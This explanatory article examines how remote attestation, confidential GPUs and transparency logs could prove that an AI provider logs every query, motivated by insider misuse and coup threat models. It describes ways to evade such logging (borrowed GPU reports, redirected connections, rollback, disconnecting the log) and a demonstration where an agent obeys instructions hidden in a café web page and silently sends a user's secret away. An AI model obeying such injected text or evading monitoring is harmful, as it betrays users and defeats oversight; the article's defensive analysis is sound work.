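# Remote attestation as proof that an AI provider logs its queries

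## What would it mean to verify that an AI provider logs queries?

Remote attestation lets someone remotely check which software a computer is running. Hardware inside the computer signs a statement that identifies the software, and a person or program elsewhere verifies the signature before sending any data. AI companies have used it mainly to reassure people about privacy. In principle, a provider could also use it to show customers that its servers record every query to a model in a log that the provider cannot alter without detection. No deployed AI service appears to offer that proof.

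People want this verification because they worry about insiders. AI companies use their newest models before they sell them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put this period at weeks or months. Their example is Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic with skills useful for cyberattacks, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls what staff have in such a period "privileged access" and says it may extend to the whole company or only to a few teams or executives.

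Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the worst use of unmonitored access to an AI model. A handful of people with sole use of a model better than any human expert at weapons design, hacking and political strategy might be able to seize control of a state. Ordinary employees would probably face restrictions on such a model, but Forethought says chief executives "could demand unrestricted access without monitoring", citing their own productivity or the company's legal exposure, and their staff would find it hard to stop them. Some internal models also lack the refusals built into the versions customers use. Forethought quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains its research-only models to answer even when the answer would be unsafe. Forethought acknowledges that the scenario assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report came out.

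Anyone planning a coup with a model's help would probably ask it many questions, and an accurate record of those questions would reveal the plan. But the AI provider keeps the record, and the people with the most to hide may be able to order an engineer to turn off the logging.

### What published proposals ask for

Forethought asks AI developers to log activity systematically and review it for patterns, alongside information about each user's role and duties, because some misuse shows only over many sessions. For models without guardrails, it suggests allowing access only through interfaces that log and monitor use, or only with the permission of several people. Where a company keeps a powerful strategic capability to itself, Forethought wants the logs and transcripts to go to several trusted parties, including board members, auditors, legislators and journalists. For hacking capabilities,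 it also asks for strong arguments that nobody can compromise the monitoring system itself. This request comes closest to attestation, although an argument is weaker than a check that an outsider can run.

Forethought also admits that review after the fact is much help only if the culprit needs many bad answers from the model, and that in a military system, a single bad answer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

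Other authors want similar records for different reasons. The essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* asks companies, as a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. Its main concern is that an AI system might scheme against its developer or escape. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, are concerned with tampering, including by insiders who act because of ideology, a grievance or foreign recruitment. They want tamper-proof logs of changes to the filters on training data, and a record of who approved each deployment. They also want developers to check periodically that the model on their servers matches a known fingerprint, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

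In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic aims to move toward an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, with centralized records of all its critical AI development activities. AI systems would search those records for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. This is a serious commitment to internal logging, but Anthropic would hold the records and run the search, so customers would have to take its word that the records were complete.

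### The proposal in four steps

Attestation would let the customer check part of this directly:

1. The provider's server runs code that logs every query.
2. Hardware in the server computes a fingerprint of that code and signs it.
3. The customer's software verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If the two differ, or the signature is false, the customer's software sends nothing.

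Remote attestation is attractive because it lets customers detect when someone removes the logging. Forethought notes that a power-seeking leader could take away many internal safeguards, and such a leader could order engineers to delete a few lines of logging code. On an attested server, the deletion changes the fingerprint, every customer's software detects the change, and the company loses business until it restores the code.

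That argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attested code governs the company's privileged staff, meaning the employees and executives who can reach the model, its weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) or its servers by routes closed to customers. The second is that customers would actually leave. Banerjee and Aarne give some reason to doubt the second assumption, because they think market incentives alone are unlikely to fund the research and engineering that AI integrity needs. They were writing about tampering in general, so applying their doubt to query logging is an inference.

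### The terms, with a shop till as the example

Suppose a town requires its shops to record every sale, and a shopkeeper is tempted to sell some goods off the books. The town's tills come in sealed cases that the shopkeeper cannot open. The equivalent of the sealed case on a server is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can prove what it loaded.

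Each till computes a fingerprint of the program inside it. For a server, this fingerprint is called the measurement, and it is a cryptographic hash of the loaded software and its configuration. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the input. The tax inspector has read the approved till program and published its fingerprint. For a server, the published fingerprint is called the reference value, which is the measurement a client expects and compares with the reported one.

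The till sends its fingerprint, under the manufacturer's seal, to any shopper who telephones to ask for it. In remote attestation, a machine's hardware likewise signs a statement of which software the machine has loaded, and someone checks that statement from a distance. The shopper who compares the two fingerprints and decides whether to buy there corresponds to the relying party, who uses the attestation to decide whether to use the service.

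Under mandatory logging, the server code releases no answer unless it has first recorded the query. The record goes into a transparency log, an append-only record in which readers can detect later deletion or alteration. A cash register would work similarly if its approved program opened the drawer only after printing the sale on a numbered roll that the public could inspect for lines cut out or written over.

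If the fingerprint of a server's software matches the reference value, the server is running the approved program, but that program may not log queries. To believe that it does, an AI customer would depend on somebody who had read the program's code and could connect it to the reference value.

Seven parties have a part in the arrangement, and one company may fill several of the roles.

| Party | Part in the proposal | At the shop |
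|---|---|---|
| Customer | Checks the attestation and sends queries; the relying party | Shopper |
| Provider | Owns the model and sells access to it | Shopkeeper |
| Provider's staff | Maintain the servers, and may have other routes to the model | Shop assistants with storeroom keys |
| Cloud host | Owns the building and the machines, if the provider rents them | Landlord |
| Chip maker | Certifies the hardware key that signs the measurement | Till manufacturer |
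| Log operator | Keeps the transparency log | Keeper of the roll |
| Auditor | Reads the code, and perhaps the log | Tax inspector |

A log entry has to contain enough information to expose someone. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents with wide permissions, lists the fields that compliance guidance expects in these agents' audit records. They include the agent's identity, the human who authorised it, the data it touched, the operation, and a timestamp that nobody can change unnoticed. A log of only query text would fall well short of this. Forethought's reviewers could hardly compare a query with its author's official duties without a record of who the author was.

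### The same tool for a different purpose

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute all process users' data inside protected hardware to assure them that the company running the servers cannot read what they send. These services have to show, through a signed measurement of their code, that the code keeps none of that data. A logging service would use the same kind of measurement to show that its code records every query.

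Experience with the privacy services is therefore only indirect evidence about the proposal. Inferring from it is fairly safe for the shared machinery, such as signatures, hashes and sealed hardware, but much less safe for customers' behaviour. Customers who check a privacy service are protecting their own data, while those who check a logging service have to accept the recording of their own queries and gain mostly from the recording of other people's, above all those of the provider's executives. Many customers currently want less recording. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, mentions that the company offers many of its customers "zero data retention".

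Protected hardware has uses besides privacy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites an evaluation of a small language model inside secure enclaves (a form of TEE), which kept each side's secrets from the other, but adds that the technique must become much more efficient before it can work for frontier models. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production servers and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights, which is meant to defend against attackers who modify a model after training. During this work, Anthropic also began to sign all of its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that its models read and write, and the signing has already caught one harmless glitch. The prototype's check does not prove logging, which would require connecting a query to a record.

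### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The least a customer might want to know is whether the server logged their own query. A log receipt, which is a signed statement from the log that a given record has been entered, would be good evidence of this. But it wouldn't show that anyone else's queries were logged. A provider could give every paying customer a valid receipt and still have a setting that keeps the chief executive's queries out of the log.

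"This server logged every query it answered" is a claim about code, and attestation can support it in a way that a receipt cannot. If the measurement matches a program that somebody has read, and that program cannot answer a query without logging it, the assurance covers strangers' queries as well as the customer's own. A tamper-resistant log would not be enough, because an entry that was never written leaves no sign of erasure. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* points out that most of the literature is about making logs immutable, and that whether a log stays complete under real load is a separate question.

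*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cautions that a credential proving which process is running on a machine does not guarantee what that process will do next. The paper is about AI agents, whose output can vary even when the input is the same. A logging routine is ordinary code, and someone who has read it can predict its behaviour much better than a model's. The caution therefore probably applies less strongly to logging, though it still applies to errors that the reader missed.

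To address the worry about coups, a provider would have to show that it logged every use of the model, and attestation of a single server does not establish that. Otsuka and colleagues observe that people can copy a model's weights and run many separate instances at once. An executive with a copy of the weights and some spare machines could therefore run the model without using the attested server. Forethought suggests logged interfaces, but notes that they would also require strong security for the weights.

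A provider that promised to log every use of its model would have to say whether the promise covered fine-tuned copies. Technical staff often make these in their research by training a copy of the model further on new data, and Forethought warns that any such run could produce a version that acts against the original rules. An outsider might instead ask the provider to account for its computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that confidence about how a company used large amounts of computing power could help to rule out unaudited systems, but lists the methods for gaining that confidence among its research priorities.

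The proposal also depends on a model having outside customers, who enforce it by refusing to use a server that fails the check. A company's strongest model may not have any yet. During the weeks when Mythos Preview was used only inside Anthropic, the public had no service to check or stop using.

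## How does a client check what software a GPU server is running?

For a model with outside customers, the check has to cover both the CPU and the GPU. The CPU, a server's general-purpose processor, runs the program that receives each query and would also run the logging code. The GPU (graphics processing unit) does the model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, which Red Hat (2026) describes as the first GPU to protect code and data in use, shows how a client can check both.

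### Why the client needs two reports

On the CPU side, the provider runs its software in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a physical computer, the host. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory so that the host cannot read it. Intel calls this feature Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Both companies' processors can sign a report of what the virtual machine loaded.

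The GPU lies outside that encrypted memory. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) analyzed the H100's security design as far as outsiders can. They point out that a GPU must hold code and data in unencrypted form to work on them, and that whoever controls the host may be able to watch or alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU. In a GPU's ordinary mode, the host's administrators can also read and change its memory and control settings.

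This matters for logging even though the logging code runs on the CPU. An administrator with that kind of access could probably copy the model's weights out of the GPU, or send the GPU work without going through the logging program. The CPU's report would still look normal. This is an inference, because Gu and colleagues studied data privacy, not the completeness of logs.

A GPU report alone would not be enough either, because it covers the firmware (low-level software) running on the GPU but not the driver, the CPU-side program that controls the GPU. A malicious driver could interfere with the encryption between the two processors. CENSUS, a security company that tested a TDX server with an H100 on Google's cloud, describes this weakness in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The CPU's report therefore has to cover the driver.

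### From a key in the chip to two signed reports

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each H100. When the GPU starts, several small control processors inside it boot in sequence, and each runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The GPU then combines its secret key with measurements of that firmware to produce an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. A chain of certificates links the attestation key to the burned-in key, and that key to NVIDIA.

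NVIDIA publishes only an outline of this sequence, so Gu and colleagues pieced it together from driver code, patents, talks and a forum post. They could not determine which of two internal processors prepares the report, but they think this makes no difference to security because both are inside the protected part of the chip.

Next, the driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. Data travelling between them waits in a buffer that the host can reach, so the sender encrypts or signs it before putting it there. The GPU also blocks the host from most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's registers from outside, 7.94% returned a value in ordinary mode and 0.02% in protected mode. The 0.02% amounted to 1,042 readable fields, whose purpose NVIDIA has not published. They also found that some information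 about commands travels unencrypted, and that a hostile host could use it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

The GPU can now sign its report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The CPU produces a separate report on the virtual machine. On an Intel processor, it contains several measurements under rather forbidding names:

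| Measurement | What it covers | Would deleting the logging code change it? |
|---|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Intel's own TDX software | No |
| MRTD | The virtual machine's firmware | No |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | What loads afterwards, such as the core of the operating system | Yes, if measurement continues as far as the logging program |
| GPU records | The GPU's firmware and configuration | No |

The last column is an inference from CENSUS's description of the fields, and it shows that a client could easily check the wrong thing. The processor automatically measures the virtual machine's firmware, but someone has to set up the rest of the chain so that each piece of software measures the next one before starting it, or checks the disk against a known hash. CENSUS recommends such methods for the GPU driver, and a logging program would need them too.

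### The client's side of the check

CENSUS built a client and a server to try out the whole exchange, which ran as follows:

1. The client picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and a certificate for the public one. It puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate into a field of the CPU report that it can fill as it likes.
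3. The client verifies the signature on the CPU report and compares the measurements with its reference values.
4. The client confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the hash matches the certificate it received.
5. The client opens an encrypted connection using that certificate. Over this connection, the server attests its GPU and returns a result signed by NVIDIA's verification service.
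6. The client checks the GPU result against its own policy, and only then sends its data.

The nonce shows that the report is fresh. Without it, a provider could save a report from a day when the logging code was present, delete the code, and keep sending the old report.

The certificate hash guards against a provider that forwards the client's attestation request to an attested server but handles its queries on a different one. A nonce does not prevent this, because the attested server returns a correct and fresh report. The defence is to put the public key into the signed report and keep the private key inside the measured virtual machine. No other machine, even one owned by the provider, can then read what the client encrypts with the public key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on attacks against attested connections, rates designs that bind the server's certificate into the report as robust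 and those that bind only a nonce as weak.

For the GPU, the reference values come from NVIDIA, which publishes signed lists of acceptable measurements. The verifier looks up the list for the driver and firmware versions in the report. For the virtual machine, the reference values have to come from whoever built the software, or from someone who has rebuilt it from source. CENSUS started from a public Ubuntu Linux image and predicted one of the four RTMR values exactly. It could also reproduce the firmware measurement with a tool from Google, although part of that firmware's source code is closed. It found no way to reproduce the measurement of Intel's TDX software, so an outsider has to accept that value without checking it.

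### Tying the two reports together

Two genuine reports do not prove that the CPU and the GPU are working together. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPU reports do not name the virtual machine using the GPU. In the TEE.fail attack, which requires physical access to a server, researchers exploited this by "borrowing" a valid report from one GPU to make it appear that another was running in protected mode.

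Composite attestation is a single check that covers both protected environments. Intel (2026) offers it through Intel Trust Authority. Software on the server collects evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU and sends it to Intel. Intel verifies the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and returns one signed token with both results. The check therefore needs both companies' services to be available. Intel warns that it issues no token if NVIDIA's service is down, though Intel Trust Authority can reduce that dependence by checking the GPU's evidence with a local verifier.

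The virtual machine can also join the reports by placing the GPU's signed report in the free field of its own CPU report, so that a single signature covers both. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this.

All these methods probably rely on measured code in the virtual machine to report accurately which GPU it is using. A client that has verified this code has reason to believe that the virtual machine is connected to that GPU. TEE.fail bypasses this check because an attacker who has extracted the CPU's signing key can forge the CPU report as well.

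### A worked example

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype of a private AI service and measures the overhead of each part of the check. The prototype runs Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. It uses one H100 GPU attached to a TDX virtual machine.

The inference node runs the model. A gateway stores attestation tokens and passes encrypted queries to the node, but has no keys to decrypt them. The client checks the token and encrypts the query. When the node starts, it creates a key pair. To include the public key in the composite attestation, Intel's service combines it with a nonce, hashes the result, and puts the hash in the signed token.

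The client then verifies Intel's signature on the token and compares the token's contents with a policy. The policy requires, for example, that nobody can open the virtual machine with debugging tools and that the GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's list. Finally, the client recomputes the hash from the nonce and the node's public key. If any check fails, the client sends no query.

| Item | Time |
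|---|---|
| Full attestation, first run | 3,305 ms |
| Full attestation, later runs | 2,032 ms |
| The client's three checks | 1.53 ms |
| Attestation cost per query, if 100 queries share one token | 21.9 ms |
| Attestation cost per query, if 1,000 queries share one token | 3.6 ms |

Attesting for every query would add about two seconds to each one, which few users would tolerate. The prototype avoids this by reusing each token for up to five minutes. One user sending queries back to back would complete about 200 in that time, so attestation would add an average of roughly 11 ms per query. Encrypting the query itself takes microseconds.

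The key binding should prevent a provider from swapping the software during the five minutes in which a token can be reused. The private key exists only in the memory of the attested virtual machine, and a restart produces a new key. If the provider started a different program, it could not read queries that clients had encrypted for the old program. The nonce in this design comes from Intel's service, though, so the client has to judge freshness by the token's expiry time. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a commercial AI service with the same kind of check, the customer's software sends its own nonce whenever it fetches a key on AMD machines, but on Intel machines it accepts a token that is valid for a few minutes.

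To measure the total slowdown, *OpenPcc* compares the prototype with an ordinary service that has the same gateway but no protection. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous queries, the median delay before the first token of an answer rose by 6.73%. The largest rise was 28.9%, for a single very short prompt, where the GPU had so little to do that fixed overhead made up a larger share of the delay. After the first token, the median slowdown was 3.78%.

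The prototype falls short of its design in a way that would be a serious problem for logging. In its security analysis, *OpenPcc* has the client compare the firmware, kernel and application code with published values. But among the CPU measurements, the description of the working client mentions only MRTD, which covers the firmware. The client also accepts a processor whose security updates are out of date. If a logging service copied these settings, its clients would probably not detect the removal of the logging code. The prototype also lacks a software image that outsiders can rebuild and a public log of approved measurements, which *OpenPcc* lists as future work.

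### How much does protection slow a model down?

A provider could reasonably refuse the whole proposal if protected servers were much slower. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported encouraging early results for three models run with vLLM 0.5.4 on the H100 and its successor, the H200. On an H100 handling one query at a time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 6.85% of its speed, and its first token arrived 19% later. A compressed 70-billion-parameter model showed no measurable slowdown, but it produced only about 2.5 tokens per second even without protection, which is slow enough to hide a delay.

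The delay comes from moving data between the processors, so work that moves a lot of data slows down most. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100 and found that the unprotected machine did 45–70% more work. A provider that keeps one model loaded all day would avoid most of that slowdown.

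NVIDIA claims that protected inference on Blackwell, its newer generation of GPUs, reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. It tested Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on a B300 system with Intel TDX and a serving program called SGLang, using between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging just under 4% across 14 results, so the 98% figure is close to the best case.

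*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports much larger losses on the same type of GPU. With vLLM's default settings, throughput fell by 13–27% when the server was busy, but only about 1% when requests arrived at a slow, fixed rate. The GPU's own arithmetic ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the loss came from the way vLLM sends data to the GPU, in many small transfers that are meant to overlap. In protected mode, the transfers run one at a time, and each adds a fixed delay of about a third of a millisecond. Changing one setting cut the loss on a 27-billion-parameter model from about 21% to 9%. Most of these results are from single runs, so small differences mean little.

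Configuration seems to explain most of the disagreement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found losses of 1–3% on well-configured B200 servers, compared with 30–40% in the bad cases on standard software. NVIDIA's test used a version of SGLang with fixes for some of the same problems that Yin and Wang found in vLLM. A competent provider could probably keep the loss to a few percent, but most of these figures come from companies with a business interest in protected computing. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin, Wang and Zhu work for Phala.

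None of these benchmarks included query logging. The text of every query already passes through the virtual machine on its way to the GPU, so recording it there should not require extra transfers between the processors. Writing the record and waiting for a log receipt would take time that the published figures don't include.

### Models that need several GPUs

OpenPcc's single H100 is too small for a frontier model, which has to be split across several GPUs. Support for protecting several GPUs together has improved since Gu and colleagues ran their tests, when protected mode on their H100 server worked with only one GPU at a time. Hopper, the H100's generation, later gained a mode that gives one customer all the GPUs in a machine and treats the connections between them as private. NVIDIA says its Blackwell B200 and B300 systems support protected computing across up to eight GPUs, with encryption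 on the links between them. Intel's composite attestation can cover up to eight GPUs in one request, and returns a result for each GPU and an overall pass or fail.

The performance loss from the extra encryption appears to be acceptable. Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model on B200s and measured a loss of about 1.5% with four GPUs and about 3% with eight. The loss was larger for training, at 10–13%.

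Blackwell GPUs exchange data through switches, and software on the host decides which GPUs form a group and where their traffic goes. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify each GPU and see whether the connections are healthy, but cannot verify the host software or the routes it has programmed. The customer has to trust the host for these, which is a problem when the host's owner is the party under suspicion.

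There is also no settled way to attest a model that spans several machines. *OpenPcc* notes that nobody has yet specified how a composite report should describe such a model. Cohere's service covers many machines by requiring every copy of the deployment to pass the same policy, which works when each copy answers its own queries. If one copy were spread over several machines, the measured code on each machine would presumably have to verify the others by attestation before sharing work with them, and the client would need a way to confirm that this had happened.

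### What a passed check establishes

If the check succeeds, the client has good evidence that it is talking to protected hardware from the named manufacturers, that the virtual machine loaded the software with the expected measurement, and that only this virtual machine can read what the client sends. This evidence depends on the security of the manufacturers' keys and the physical security of the server.

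The check identifies the software but does not show whether it can be trusted. Cohere acknowledges in its documentation that attested code "still has to be trustworthy", and says that customers can inspect its source code and rebuild it to confirm the measurement. A logging service would need to be just as open, so that someone could look for ways it might answer a query without logging it.

A passed check also does not show that the provider has no other servers. A measurement identifies a program, not a machine, and *TEE Anchor* describes attacks that exploit this by redirecting a connection to a different machine with an identical measurement. A customer's check would never reveal an executive's spare machines that have no attestation.

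## How could an attested server prove that each query was logged?

An attested server could withhold each answer until a transparency log has signed a receipt for the query. The client would then have that receipt and a measurement that identifies the server's program. It would also need to verify that the program contains the logging code.

The protocol below is an inference from systems built for privacy, billing and auditing. The closest appears to be CORDE (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*).

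### The protocol

1. The client checks the server's attestation, then encrypts its query together with a random number and sends both.
2. The server's measured code decrypts them and computes a single hash of the query and the random number.
3. The code sends the log a record with this hash, the account that asked, the model's name and the time.
4. The log adds the record and returns a log receipt.
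5. The code verifies the signature on the receipt. Without a valid receipt, it stops.
6. The model answers the query.
7. The code hashes the answer and sends the log a second record, which links this hash to the first record.
8. When the second receipt arrives, the code releases the answer and both receipts to the client.
9. The client hashes its own copies of the query and the answer, compares the results with the receipts, and asks the log for an inclusion proof, which shows that the records are really in the log.

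The server has to log each query before it releases the answer. If it answered first, someone could switch it off before it logged the query and keep an answer that had left no record. Shiina and colleagues set a similar rule for CORDE, which must not send any data it cannot record. A provider could save time by starting the model while the code waits for the receipt, because only the release of the answer has to wait.

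The random number protects short queries from people who read the log. Without it, a reader could guess a likely query, hash the guess and look for a match. Guan (2026) warns of this attack in *AEX*, a proposal for signed receipts from AI services, and recommends a random number from the client. Wang and Tian (2026) point out in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* that if a reader knows a request was one of two candidates, a public hash can reveal which one.

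An investigator needs to read the query, so a hash alone would not help. The record would have to include or point to an encrypted copy of the text, and somebody would have to decide who may decrypt it.

### Finding one record among a billion

A client could check for its query by downloading and searching the whole log, but a popular model's log would soon hold billions of records. Transparency logs typically avoid this problem with a Merkle tree, which lets the log's operator prove that the log contains a record by sending only a few hashes.

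To build the tree, the log hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. It then signs and publishes this hash, called the root. A change to any record would change the root.

Suppose the log has eight records and a client wants to check record 3. The log sends three hashes: one for record 4, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 8 together. The client hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash for record 4, and then combines that with the other two in turn. If the final hash equals the signed root, record 3 is in the tree.

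Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 2^30 records, or about 1.07 billion, therefore needs 30 hashes. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces hashes of 32 bytes, so the size of the proof is:

30 × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

At 100 million records a day, a log would reach that size in under 11 days. After a year it would hold 36.5 billion records, but the proof would have grown to only 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes.

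The inclusion proof guards against a log that signs receipts and then leaves out the records, because the proof connects a record to a root that other readers can see. A receipt is only a signed claim that the log has added the record. The log can also prove, with a similarly small number of hashes, that a new root extends an old one. A client that has kept an old root can use this second proof to detect whether any record that root covered was later removed.

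### Answers that arrive a few words at a time

Most AI services send an answer in pieces while the model is still producing it. The server cannot hash the finished answer before it sends the first words, so the second half of the protocol has to change. The query record can stay the same because the whole query arrives before the model starts.

For the answer, the code can keep a running hash. In Guan's design, the chain begins with a hash of the request. For each new piece, the server hashes the piece with its position, and then hashes the result with the chain so far:

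chain(i) = H( chain(i−1), H(i, piece i) )

The final value depends on the content, order and number of the pieces, so a client that computes the same chain will notice if anyone removes, inserts or swaps a piece. The server signs the final value when the answer is complete. It can also sign checkpoints before then, so that a client whose connection breaks still has proof of what it received up to the last checkpoint.

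Wang and Tian built a similar system. Their program forwards each piece immediately and signs a closing record at the end. With 32 simultaneous requests, closing and verification took at most about 0.4 ms for 95% of requests.

If the server streams its answers, someone who wanted no record of an answer could read almost all of it and then cut the server's power before the closing record reached the log. The query would still be logged. To capture the answer too, the server could log each block of text before releasing it. CORDE takes about 43 ms to log a record, so logging a long answer in ten blocks would add roughly 0.43 seconds and create ten records instead of one. This may not be worth doing, because a reviewer with the query could run it again on the same model and probably get a similar answer.

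### Rollback, split view and outages

A log's operator can mislead readers even when every signature is genuine. In a rollback, for example, the operator restores a copy of the log made before an embarrassing record was added. A new reader would see nothing wrong with the old copy, but a reader who had kept a later root would notice that the log had shrunk.

CORDE also protects readers who have kept nothing. Its log runs inside a TEE, where the operator cannot change it, and several machines hold copies of its latest state. A reader sends the log a fresh random number. The log signs this number together with n, the number of records it holds for that reader, and the reader checks that it has received every record from 1 to n. This protection would fail if the operator could copy or rewind the memory inside the TEE, which Shiina and colleagues assume it cannot do.

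In a split view, the operator shows different versions of the log to different readers. Clients might find their records in one version while auditors read another. Readers can detect this by comparing roots, or independent witnesses can sign each root after checking that it extends the previous one. Two different signed roots for a log of the same length are proof of cheating. Running the log in a TEE is not enough, because the provider could run two logs with the approved software and both would pass attestation. CORDE addresses this by tying each server to the key of one particular log.

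The log may also go offline, by accident or because someone unplugged it. The server's code must then either refuse queries or answer them without logging them.

If the server refuses to answer queries it can't log, the whole service fails whenever the log does. Replicating the log reduces this risk. CORDE's log runs on three machines and can keep working if one fails.

Answering queries while the log is unreachable would keep customers happy but would give insiders an easy way around the log. An executive could have someone disconnect the log for an hour and use the model without leaving a record. The server would pass every attestation check during that hour, because the approved program includes the exception, so its measurement would not change. As a compromise, the server could store the records and send them later, but someone could destroy them before the log came back.

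A provider that wants to claim its server logs every query therefore has to refuse service when the log is down. CORDE does this for the data it records. When Shiina and colleagues made writes to the log fail, the system did not send the data.

Destroying the log is harder to guard against. If too many of CORDE's log machines crash together, the log's keys are permanently lost, and a replacement log starts with a new key. Anyone who asks for the old records gets an error, which may look like the result of an accident. A provider with something to hide might accept the suspicion this would cause. The obvious remedy is for outsiders to keep copies, and Shiina and colleagues suggest copies for individual users, or a read-only archive, as future extensions.

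### How CORDE works

Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany designed CORDE for AI agents that handle private data. The agent and its model run in a confidential virtual machine, but the agent sometimes has to send data outside, for example to a search engine. Under CORDE's "confine or declare" principle, user data stays inside unless the system first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why. The user can read these records later.

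CORDE therefore logs disclosures of user data, not queries. If a user asks a question and the answer goes only to that user, CORDE records nothing.

In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address without telling the user. The agent did so and replied with only the opening hours. But CORDE had logged the outgoing request, including the secret, so the user could find out what had happened.

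#### Recording before sending

The agent's program keeps user data in a wrapper that ordinary code cannot open or send. To send the data, the program must call a function that writes a record to the log. The program can send the version this function returns only after the log confirms the record, and only once, to the recipient named in the record.

A separate tool searches the code for ways around this function. It examined 41,622 low-level statements, including code from outside libraries, in under eight minutes. It does not examine vLLM, the program that runs the model. Shiina and colleagues assume that vLLM keeps users' data separate and does not communicate with the outside.

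#### Tying the server to one log

When CORDE's log starts, it creates a pair of keys inside its TEE, and the public key serves as its identity. Each server starts with one log's key and cannot switch to another while it runs. Before sending data, the client attests the server, asks which log key it uses, and compares the reply with the key the provider published. When the client later reads its records, it checks their signatures with the same key. If the provider showed the client a different log, the signatures would not match.

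This is enough for CORDE's purpose, because each user needs to see only their own records, but it would leave a gap in query logging. The provider supplies the log key when it starts a server, so the same software can run with a different log. A provider could run a second server with an identical measurement, connect it to a second log, and reserve both for executives. Customers of the first server wouldn't notice. To close the gap, the provider could build the permitted log key into the measured software, or auditors could require a complete list of logs. Both remedies are inferences from CORDE's design.

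#### Assumptions about the provider

Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider may want to look at private data but will not do anything that users could detect, for fear of losing their trust. For example, the provider could hide a secret inside a harmless-looking message, but under this assumption it would not, because the message would stay in the log for others to examine. Shiina and colleagues also assume that the TEE hardware is secure and that the system identifies its users correctly.

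Some of these assumptions look weaker for query logging. People planning a coup might not care what customers thought of them afterwards. Because the provider runs the account system, its staff could probably create an account under a false name. The query would then be logged, but under the wrong name.

#### Tests on an H100

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on Microsoft's cloud with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on one H100 in protected mode. The agent attempted 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with mock versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Those services ran outside the confidential virtual machine, so CORDE had to record every call to them. For comparison, they ran the same agent on protected hardware without the records.

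| | Without records | CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
| Tasks solved | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
| Tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Time spent recording, per task | – | 0.80 s |
| Time per record | – | 43 ms |

CORDE increased the mean time by 0.44%. The agent solved only 13% of the tasks, but it made the same calls and gave the same answers in both runs, so its poor score does not undermine the comparison.

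Recording added little to the total time partly because each task took over two and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent running the model. An ordinary query is much shorter. When Wang and Tian sent 30 live requests through their own system, the median completion time was about 3.3 seconds. Two records of 43 ms each would add about 2.6% to that, but this is a rough estimate because it combines figures from two systems.

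Shiina and colleagues also checked whether the log was complete. The servers that received the agent's tool requests kept their own records, and all 13,402 requests matched CORDE's log one to one, including their details. This is good evidence, though not a formal proof, that the system records what it should in normal use. A provider could test query logging similarly by counting the queries that reach the model and comparing them with the log.

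### Could one log keep up?

CORDE's log leveled off at about 880 records a second, each containing about a kilobyte of text. When Shiina and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 256, the 95th-percentile delay rose from 153 to 399 ms, while throughput hardly changed.

Suppose a provider answers 100 million queries a day. This number is an assumption, not a measurement. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average load would be:

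100,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 1,157 queries a second

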